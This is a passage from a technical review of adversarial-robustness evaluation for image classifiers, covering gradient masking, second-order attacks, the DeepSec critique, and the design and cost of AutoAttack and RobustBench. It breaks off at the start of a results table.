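### The Hessian of a piecewise-linear network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and within one piece its logits are z = Jx + b, where each row of the matrix J is the gradient of one logit. Let p be the vector of class probabilities, and let y be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y, and its second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Multiplying by J converts both into derivatives with respect to the input:

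g = Jᵀ(p − y)

H = Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J

In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) derived this Hessian to explain networks' predictions. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives the two formulas side by side.

The curvature along a direction r has a simple interpretation. If aᵢ is the rate at which logit i changes in that direction, then

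rᵀHr = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ)²

This is the variance of the rates aᵢ, weighted by the class probabilities. A variance is never negative, so within one piece the loss can only curve upwards or run straight. The variance is zero when one class has all the probability.

With two classes, the connection to the gradient is easy to see. Let q be the probability of the wrong class and d the gradient of the wrong logit minus that of the correct one. Then

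g = q · d

H = q(1 − q) · ddᵀ

At q = 0.3 the two factors are 0.3 and 0.21. As the network becomes more confident, both shrink in proportion to q. In the earlier distilled network example, q was too small for the computer to store, so the gradient and the Hessian both came out as zero. With exact arithmetic, a Newton attack could divide the gradient by the Hessian and recover the direction d, but then FGSM would work too. A higher-order attack therefore doesn't overcome this kind of masking, but rescaling the logits does.

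This conclusion also holds for smooth activation functions. Their second derivatives add Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)∇²zᵢ to the Hessian of the loss, but that term also vanishes when p reaches y. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varies these second derivatives to study their effect on adversarial training.

Curvature may add little even before the numbers round to zero. Singla and colleagues prove that when there are many classes and the prediction is highly confident, the Hessian has only one important direction, which is nearly parallel to the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their first-order and second-order explanations of a network's predictions were almost the same when its confidence was high and differed when it was low. They expect the result to extend to adversarial examples. If it does, curvature is most useful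 on images the network is already unsure about.

The Hessian also misses the bends between pieces. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* illustrates this with a function that jumps up at 1 and again at 2. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, yet the function is neither flat nor convex. A ReLU network can similarly build an arch like t(8 − t)/16 from pieces that are straight or curve slightly upwards, joined at downward bends. An attacker can detect such an arch by comparing gradients at two points, but not from the exact Hessian at one of them.

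### Three reasons why first-order attacks fail

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) looked for causes of inflated robustness scores in networks not designed as defences. They found three, and only the last has much to do with curvature.

The first is a loss close to zero, as in defensive distillation. Ordinary training can produce it too, especially when nothing discourages large weights. One CIFAR-10 network kept 6.26% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255. When Lee and Chandrakasan aimed the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again, accuracy fell to 0.10%. They had given ordinary PGD extra random starts to offset the targeted attack's additional attempts.

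The second cause is the kinks in the network. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, but the attack may switch it on. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 switched about 8% of the ReLUs in one network and about 21% of its max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. Lee and Chandrakasan used BPDA to replace both with smooth functions in the backward pass. This usually changed accuracy by about a point, but for one network trained on photographs of house numbers it lowered accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69%.

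Third, some networks require more attack steps. A CIFAR-10 network with an excessive penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy after 5 steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%, so its apparent advantage came from stopping the attack early.

Here curvature helped. Lee and Chandrakasan estimated the direction in which the gradient changes fastest by taking a random direction d and comparing two gradients:

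Hd ≈ [ ∇ℓ(x + ηd) − ∇ℓ(x) ] / η

One variant of PGD starts in the direction of Hd instead of at a random point. Estimating Hd takes two of the five available gradient computations, leaving three for PGD steps. With the same amount of computation, this start reduced accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and a different approximation of the Newton direction reduced it to 3.60%. Since 100 ordinary PGD steps lowered accuracy further than either, using curvature saved computation here but didn't reveal adversarial examples that first-order attacks couldn't find.

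They then applied their remedies to CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, again with the same number of gradients for PGD. The table gives accuracies for a budget of 4/255.

| Training | FGSM | FGSM with remedies | PGD | PGD with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Spectral normalisation | 31.50% | 9.86% | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 24.93% | 23.18% | 12.80% | 12.79% |
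| PGD training | 67.62% | 66.46% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

The network with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, lost more than two thirds of its score under both attacks. The PGD-trained network lost about one point under each, so its robustness doesn't depend on these three problems.

The same remedies weaken one argument for large networks. Of two conventionally trained networks of the same design, the one that was 16 times wider appeared 10.14 points more robust under PGD. With the first two remedies, the difference shrank to 0.41 points, so the wider network had appeared more robust mostly because PGD worked less well on it. This doesn't contradict the finding that PGD *training* needs a large network.

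### A larger claim for second-order attacks

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, report that using curvature helps attacks against PGD-trained networks too. Their attack follows H⁻¹g, the Newton step with its sign reversed. Inverting H would take too much computation, so they approximate the step by a weighted sum of g, Hg, H²g and so on. They compute each product from the difference between two gradients, without storing the Hessian.

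On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, the paper reports 42.86% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack and 38.19% under its own attack, which uses curvature. The last figure would mean that using curvature helps find adversarial examples that AutoAttack, a strong set of other attacks, misses.

Their attack uses much more computation than PGD in this comparison. It needs fewer than four iterations, but at the precision they recommend, each iteration on CIFAR-10 uses between 65 and 117 terms, and nearly every term needs another gradient. Four iterations therefore take at least 250 gradients, compared with 20 for PGD. They also report that their attack took an hour longer than AutoAttack on the whole dataset.

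There are also reasons to doubt the paper's numbers. Its clean accuracy of 80.64% and its 42.86% under PGD are identical to those Ma and colleagues published for their own adversarially trained network, so the PGD result and the second-order result may belong to different networks. The paper's MNIST table also gives SOAR the accuracies that the original SOAR paper reported on CIFAR-10. The paper justifies its choice of numerical solver by calling the Hessian "non-symmetrical", but the Hessian of a smooth function is always symmetric. The second-order result needs independent replication before it counts as evidence against the first-order conjecture.

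### Exact verification as a yardstick

For a small ReLU network, it is possible to find out how many adversarial examples PGD misses. The method is mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function of variables, some of which have to be whole numbers. A ReLU with input a and output v = max(0, a) has two states, which a variable s records as 0 or 1. If a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear conditions describe the unit exactly:

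v ≥ 0, v ≥ a, v ≤ u·s, v ≤ a − l(1 − s)

These force v = a when s = 1 and v = 0 when s = 0. A solver can then search all combinations of states and either return an adversarial example or prove that none exists. The number of combinations doubles with each unit whose state is uncertain, so the method becomes impractical for large networks.

Lee and Chandrakasan used this method, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake developed, on networks trained to be provably robust. PGD used five random starts and a total of 50 gradients on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

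| Data and budget | Verified robust accuracy | PGD | PGD with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40% (exact) | 54.96% | 54.09% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | at least 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | at least 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% |

Only the first row gives the true robust accuracy, which PGD overstated by 2.56 points. About one in 21 of the images that survived PGD therefore had an adversarial example. The remedies recovered a third of the difference, and Lee and Chandrakasan don't know what explains the rest. In the other rows, the solver left some images undecided, so PGD's error is at most 3.15, 1.96 and 1.09 points.

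These errors are small compared with the collapses of 2017 and 2018, and Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work that also found PGD nearly optimal on small networks. But the networks here were trained in a way that makes their robustness easier to prove, which may also make them easier to attack effectively. The results don't show how far PGD falls short of the exact value on a large network trained only on PGD examples, where nobody can compute that value.

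### When multi-step training masks gradients

Training with several steps doesn't guarantee usable gradients. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a widely used variant of adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability. Its loss for one image is

ℓ(m(x), y) + β · max KL( m(x), m(x′) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image, and the second penalises any permitted change to the image that shifts the predicted probabilities, even if it doesn't lead to a wrong label. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

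In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks repeatedly with the same settings but different random seeds. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, some runs produced masked gradients and others didn't. The table compares one run of each kind, both with β = 3 and a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Regular run | Masked run |
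|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| PGD with adjusted steps (cross-entropy) | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The masked network looks better on clean accuracy and 10-step PGD, but it is only about half as robust as the other network under AutoAttack. Part of the problem was that 10-step PGD was too weak, since a better version of PGD closed more than half of the gap to Square Attack. But every gradient attack in AutoAttack still left accuracy at 18.85% or higher, nearly seven points above the result of Square Attack, which uses random search and sees only the network's outputs.

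Li and colleagues classify a run as masked if its accuracy under 10-step PGD is at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256, all ten runs were masked at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made masking more common. Masking was rare on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was masked at β = 1 and none at the higher values.

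They suspect that the second term of the loss is responsible. Training can reduce this term by making predictions stable, or by making the attack fail to find unstable ones, much as in one-step training. When masking began in one run, the gradient of this term spiked while the first term's gradient stayed steady. In some epochs, the network classified its adversarial training images more accurately than the clean ones.

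To detect masking during training, they use the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It measures how much further the loss could rise within the budget, judging by the gradient g at the point x′ where PGD stopped:

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Take two pixels, a budget of 8 and a final gradient of (0.02, −0.01). If PGD has moved the pixels by (8, −8), FOSC is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, and to first order the loss can't increase further within the budget. If it has moved them by (8, 8), FOSC is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, because the second pixel should have moved by −8. In masked runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under 10-step PGD hardly changed.

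Li and colleagues also used FOSC to correct masking during training. Whenever it passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which pushed the weights out of the problematic region. For the seeds that had produced masked networks, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, which is about the same as in regular runs.

However, FOSC can't replace the comparison with Square Attack. It detects gradients that keep changing direction, but if the gradient is zero, both terms of the formula are zero, so a distilled network would get a perfect score.

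## DeepSec and AutoAttack: two ways to combine many attacks

Li and colleagues recognised the masked TRADES networks because they ran Square Attack as well as PGD. But running several attacks gives an evaluator several scores for the same network, which must then be combined into one overall score. DeepSec, from 2019, averaged the scores. AutoAttack, from 2020, counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. The two methods can produce very different overall scores from the same attack results.

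### A weak attack that seemed to beat a strong one

DeepSec is a software platform that Ling and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It implements many published attacks and defences in common code so that they can be compared under equal conditions. To compare defences, Ling and colleagues ran each attack on an undefended network, kept the altered images that fooled it, and tested every defended network on them. They then averaged each defence's accuracy over the attacks and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

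Some of the results looked odd. LLC is a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the network considers least likely. ILLC does the same in many small steps and is known to be much stronger. Yet on CIFAR-10 the defended networks kept an average accuracy of 58.7% under ILLC and only 39.4% under LLC, and LLC did more damage to all but one of the networks. Taken at face value, these results mean that a defence that resists a strong attack may still fail against a weaker one.

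*Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (2019), one of several complaints Nicholas Carlini filed on the project's GitHub page, traced the reversal to the choice of images. LLC had fooled the undefended network on only 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000. DeepSec therefore measured a PGD-trained network's accuracy on 134 images under LLC (61.2%) and on 1,000 under ILLC (83.7%). LLC fooled that network on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. DeepSec never tested that network on the other 866 LLC images, and LLC did better than ILLC only if more than 111 of them would have fooled it.

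The 134 images are also an unrepresentative sample. One crude step changed the undefended network's predictions on them, so they probably lay unusually close to a decision boundary.

DeepSec replied that the comparison was never meant to rank attacks. A separate part of the paper ran all the attacks on one undefended network, where ILLC outperformed LLC. Carlini accepted this but expected readers to cite the figures from the first comparison as proof that LLC is stronger against defended models, since the paper had no other comparison of the two on such models.

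### Carlini's wider critique

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, points to a second reversal. On MNIST, an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.6 succeeded less often than one allowed only 0.2, although a larger budget should never make an attacker less successful.

An unfinished draft of the critique, on Carlini's website, attributes a similar anomaly in the same results to FGSM, which always moves by the full budget. With a budget of 0.6, FGSM does not test the closer point it would reach with a budget of 0.2.

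Several of DeepSec's attacks were also weaker than they should have been. DeepSec reported that FGSM fooled an MNIST network on 30.4% of images at a budget of 0.3, but Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same network. JSMA, the attack first used against defensive distillation, reached 76% in DeepSec and 95% in an established software library. PGD reached 82.4% in DeepSec, although earlier work had reported 100%. DeepSec gave no error bars, and when Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the differences between attacks could be due to chance.

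DeepSec's version of PGD training also differed from the original. It mixed clean images into the training, used a small network where Mądry and colleagues had called for a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These differences may explain why a weaker form of adversarial training outperformed it.

Faults like these make it hard to interpret a result in which a weak attack beats a strong one. The result could reflect a real property of the defence, because no attack is strongest on every model, as Carlini and colleagues say. But the strong attack may have a bug or a bad setting, or may have been run on different images, and an evaluator can check all three in an afternoon. Until someone has done so, the sensible reading is that the strong attack has not been tested fairly. If it still loses afterwards, the evaluator needs both attacks, because each finds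 adversarial examples that the other misses.

### The authors' defence of their method

Carlini's main objection is that DeepSec generated all of its adversarial examples on undefended networks, so it tested defenses only with transfer attacks that made no queries to the defended model. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), he compares this to running existing malware on a computer that stores its bytes in an unusual order. The malware would fail, but nobody would call the computer more secure, because a malware author would only have to rewrite the code for the new order.

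The DeepSec team replied that their paper states this assumption at the start of its second section, which describes an attacker who knows the network but not the defence. They added that an attack designed for one defence depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove it is the best possible. Anyone who wanted to attack the defended networks could load them into DeepSec's code.

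The point about skill is fair, because if two defences face attackers of different ability, the comparison partly measures the attackers. But running the same PGD code directly on each defended network requires no special skill, and DeepSec did not do that either. Carlini asked that DeepSec repeat the restriction wherever it drew a general conclusion. He wrote that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted DeepSec to argue that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

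A separate exchange, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), is about DeepSec's scoring. DeepSec singled out an adversarial training method called NAT on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average accuracy, although Mądry and colleagues' method holds up better against attacks aimed at it. The DeepSec team agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but defended a "relative or statistical" notion of it. They wrote that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither withstands every attack. They also noted that Mądry and colleagues' network is robust only within the perturbation budget it was trained for.

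Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy can also express degrees of security. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network kept about 45% accuracy and PixelDefend kept 9%, so the PGD-trained network is clearly better, though neither is perfect.

Averaging over attacks would make sense if they arrived at random in known proportions, as old malware might reach an ordinary user. DeepSec's proportions came from the list of attacks it implemented. About half of these limited the largest change to any pixel, 45% limited the Euclidean distance from the original image, and 5% limited the number of changed pixels. A DeepSec average therefore describes an attacker who picks a kind of limit at random, then an attack at random, and gives up if it fails, which Carlini observes no attacker would do.

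### Scoring each input by its worst attack

The alternative is to combine the attacks image by image before computing any percentage. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For N images, the per-input worst-case accuracy is

(1/N) Σₓ minₐ c(a, x)

The minimum is 1 only if every attack fails on x. Suppose we have ten images, and attack A fools a model on images 1 to 3 while attack B fools it on images 3 to 6. A cross marks a wrong answer.

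| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 60% |
| Worst case | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 40% |

The evaluator has adversarial examples for six of the ten images, so the model's robust accuracy cannot exceed 40%. The average of the two scores, 65%, and the lower score, 60%, are also valid upper bounds, but they are looser because neither counts all six images.

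Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to take the minimum across attacks for each example first, and then average over the examples. Averaging first and then picking the most damaging attack gives 60%, which leaves out the two images that only attack A could break.

A reader also can't work out the worst-case accuracy from published scores. If a model scores 70% against attack A and 60% against attack B, its worst-case accuracy could be anything from 30%, if the attacks fooled it on entirely different images, to 60%, if B succeeded on every image where A did. Calculating the exact figure requires a record of which attack succeeded on which image.

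An evaluator can also raise an average by adding useless attacks. If attack C does nothing, the average over A, B and C is 76.7%, while the worst case stays at 40%. Adding an attack can never raise a worst-case score. Near-duplicate attacks also have little effect on it, though Carlini and colleagues consider them a waste of effort. Their example is the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. DeepSec included both, which gave that one idea twice the weight in its averages.

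Models that behave randomly need more care. If such a model gets an image wrong one time in ten with no attack, ten tries will produce at least one error 65% of the time. Counting that image as broken would mistake random error for the effect of an attack. For these models, Croce and Hein average each attack's result over five runs before choosing the more damaging attack for each image.

### AutoAttack and the step size of PGD

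Croce and Hein shared DeepSec's concern that the outcome of an evaluation depends too much on who carries it out. They found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could evaluate their defences poorly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each defence. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings directly on the defended model and scores each image by the worst result among them. Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

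A fixed step size can keep PGD from ever reaching the highest loss. If the loss peaks when a single pixel's value has risen by 3 levels, PGD with a step of 2 goes from 0 to 2, overshoots to 4, returns to 2, and keeps alternating between 2 and 4 for the rest of the run. A step of 1 would reach the peak, but if the peak were much further away, PGD would spend most of the run getting there.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 iterations it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step in either of two cases:

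1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since.

After each halving, the search restarts from the best point it has found. In the one-pixel example, the moves between 2 and 4 stop raising the loss, so the first rule cuts the step from 2 to 1 and the next move lands on 3. The run therefore explores widely at first and later refines the best result. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the large early steps. The schedule of checks scales with the length of the run, so the evaluator only has to choose the number of iterations.

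Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six ordinary versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly defences with masked gradients, where a constant step of twice the budget worked best. The average gain was modest. Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy across all the models to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that won most often.

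### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Changing the loss made more difference. With a new loss by Croce and Hein, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 48.53%, over five points lower than with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy stops giving a usable gradient when the logits are so large that the probabilities round to 0 and 1, as happened with defensive distillation.

Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, divides one difference between logits by another. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ all the logits in descending order:

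DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

It is negative when the model is right and positive when the model is wrong. If the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first belongs to the correct class, multiplying them all by 100 or adding 7 to each does not change the model's decision.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Correct minus strongest rival | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.149 | 2 | −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 |
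| 500, 300, 100, 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 200 | −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 |
| 12, 10, 8, 7 | 0.149 | 2 | −(12 − 10)/(12 − 8) = −0.5 |

Scaling the logits makes the cross-entropy far too small for 32-bit arithmetic but doesn't change DLR. The third column is the margin, which Carlini and Wagner's loss uses. 32-bit arithmetic can still represent it after this scaling, but it depends on the size of the logits, so an extreme enough scale could in principle make it fail too. On individual models, attacks with the margin loss were up to 21 points worse than attacks with DLR and never more than 5 points better.

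The first section of this report described a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues whose gradients are almost entirely zero. It classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with the targeted form of DLR.

The targeted form aims at one chosen wrong class t:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-largest logit. In that case, if the prediction is correct, the original denominator would equal the numerator, z_y − z_t, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient would be zero. Replacing the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest avoids this.

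AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, one after another, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. This helps because an untargeted attack can spend its whole run moving towards a wrong class that it never reaches. On a CIFAR-10 network by Kim and Wang, untargeted DLR left 48.41% accuracy and the targeted version left 35.93%. Neither version can be used on a classifier with only two classes, because both formulas need a third logit.

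### FAB and Square Attack

The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and calculates the shortest way there. Suppose the correct logit leads by 3, and raising the two pixels by one unit each would change this lead by 2 and by −1. If every pixel may move equally far, the smallest sufficient move is

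3 / (2 + 1) = 1

Lowering the first pixel by 1 and raising the second by 1 closes the gap exactly. If all the logits were 100 times larger, the calculation would be 300/(200 + 100), which is still 1, so FAB doesn't depend on the scale of the logits either. Real boundaries are curved, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new point while trying to stay near the original image. Its results don't depend on a budget, so one run gives a score for every budget.

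FAB needs the gradients of the logits, so it fails when those gradients are useless. It also does badly against randomised defences because its examples, like DeepFool's, lie almost on the decision boundary. Croce and Hein left it out of three of their nine tests of such defences, and in the other six it lowered accuracy much less than Auto-PGD did.

Square Attack neither computes nor estimates gradients. It picks a random square patch of the image, changes its colours as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the model's scores move towards a mistake. The patches shrink during the search. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for models whose gradients mislead the other three attacks, and allows it 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack also provides the comparison between orders used in earlier sections.

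### The re-test of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them recently published at leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had run 200 steps of PGD from 180 starting points on each image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their published 52.81%.

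The table compares Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with five others. Taghanaki and colleagues built theirs for MNIST, while the networks by Chan and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues are for CIFAR-10. The budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Clean | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
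|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Taghanaki | 98.86 | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

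Three of the four components fail badly on at least one network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowers accuracy on Pang and colleagues' network, where two other attacks succeed on every image. FAB finds no adversarial examples on Xiao and colleagues' network, so accuracy stays at its clean level. Square Attack leaves Chan and colleagues' network with 71.43% accuracy, and the network would have seemed very robust in a test that relied on gradient-free attacks. Targeted DLR is the most consistent component. Its largest shortfall against the best single attack is just under 12 percentage points, on Xiao and colleagues' network.

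The best gradient attack left the network with 32.34% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 20.44%. By the same inference as in the first section, the network's gradients are probably preventing gradient attacks from finding some adversarial examples. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and Square Attack leaves accuracy more than eight points higher, which is the normal order.

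Averaging the results of the four attacks would give the network by Xiao and colleagues a robust accuracy of 43.0% and the one by Pang and colleagues 31.3%. The second figure is almost what Pang and colleagues had claimed, even though AutoAttack fools their network on every image.

Wang and Zhang's network shows why recording results for each image matters even when two attacks have similar scores. FAB left 29.10% of test images correctly classified and targeted DLR left 29.73%, but the attacks together left only 26.93%. FAB therefore failed on at least 217 of the 10,000 test images that another attack broke.

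The re-test changed the ranking of defences as well as their scores. Zhang and Xu had claimed the highest score for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' older network. A network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with additional data, had claimed 62.5% and now led with 59.53%. The most robust models all used variations on adversarial training. Many of their scores fell by only two to five points, so the original evaluations were a little too generous, but the defences were not broken. Some designers had tested on only part of the test set, so a small share of these differences may be sampling error.

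Randomised defences lost more accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein evaluated nine combinations of model and budget. In three of them, Auto-PGD followed the average of 20 gradients at each step, as in expectation over transformation. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all nine, and the gap was more than 10 points in seven. The largest drop, from 47.6% to 9.92%, was for JEM-10, a model by Grathwohl and colleagues. Croce and Hein attacked it by reusing adversarial examples from a version with much less randomness, which works whenever the random part has little effect.

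Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. All four of its attacks have fixed settings, and some designers have built models on which all four fail.

### RobustBench and the models it accepts

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, made AutoAttack the standard test. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy on the same images under the same budgets, which avoids DeepSec's problem of comparing percentages of different sets. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, RobustBench can record the lower accuracy.

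A model has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It doesn't run an optimisation before it answers.

Most of the input-cleaning and randomised defences of 2017 and 2018 would fail at least one of these conditions. JPEG compression rounds away the gradient, random resizing gives varying outputs, and Defense-GAN searches for a matching picture before it classifies. The conditions exclude the models for which a fixed set of attacks is least likely to give a trustworthy score, though not every excluded defence is necessarily weak. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it can't be used to compare adversarial training with some of its main alternatives.

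### What a full evaluation costs

An image that survives AutoAttack goes through all four attacks in full. Auto-PGD runs for 100 iterations with cross-entropy and 900 with targeted DLR (100 for each of nine classes), and each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. FAB adds another 900 iterations, and Square Attack adds up to 5,000 forward passes. The total is about 1,900 gradients per surviving image, compared with 20 for the 20-step PGD that many papers use and the 36,000 that Qin and colleagues computed per image to get nearly the same answer. Croce and Hein put AutoAttack's computation close to the average for the evaluations they re-tested.

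Suppose 6,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images survive, and a graphics processor computes 2,000 gradients or 6,000 forward passes per second. The survivors alone take 11.4 million gradients and 30 million forward passes, or about three hours. Every network needs the same number of passes per image, so the time is proportional to the computation in each pass. A large model that needs 50 times as much computation would take about six days on the same processor. A defence that runs a second network 100 times before each answer would take about 100 times as long as a small network, or about 12 days in this example.

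Evaluators often respond by testing fewer images. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a randomised defence by Yang and colleagues that was slow to run. With 1,000 images, a score of 28% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gaps between competing defences.

Running fewer attacks is usually a better way to save time. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, targeted DLR alone came within one point of the full AutoAttack score for 21, and within 0.3 points for 19. The largest gap was 4.26 points, on a second network by Wang and Zhang. In the example above, targeted DLR alone would take 45 minutes instead of three hours.

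The shortcut is less safe elsewhere. Targeted DLR alone would have overstated accuracy by nearly 14 points on Xiao and colleagues' network and by 5.57 points on an MNIST network by Jang and colleagues. In both cases, Square Attack found most of the adversarial examples that targeted DLR missed, and on every MNIST model it came within 0.2 points of the full score by itself. Running targeted DLR and then Square Attack on the surviving images is therefore a reasonable short test while a defence is still changing. It would take a little over two hours in the same example, with most of that time spent on the 5,000 queries for each surviving image.

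## Defences that passed AutoAttack and failed adapted attacks

A defence that misleads gradient attacks and also defeats Square Attack's random search would score highly on AutoAttack. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built such a defence from ordinary components in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, it kept 90.8% accuracy (±2.5 points) under AutoAttack but 18.2% (±3.6 points) under an attack adapted to the defence.

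### A front end that barely changes the image

Boytsov and colleagues placed a small convolutional network, the front end, before a finished classifier. The front end has a skip connection, which carries the input past the layers and adds it to their output:

f(x) = x + n(x)

They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD examples, with a learning rate of about one millionth and at most one pass through the data, whereas adversarial training normally takes dozens. After so little training, the correction n(x) is tiny, so the classifier receives almost the original image and keeps its clean accuracy.

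The table shows results on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. Each ensemble has three models and picks one at random for every query. The 99% confidence intervals extend up to 6 points either way.

| Model (ResNet-18) | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | Zeroth-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
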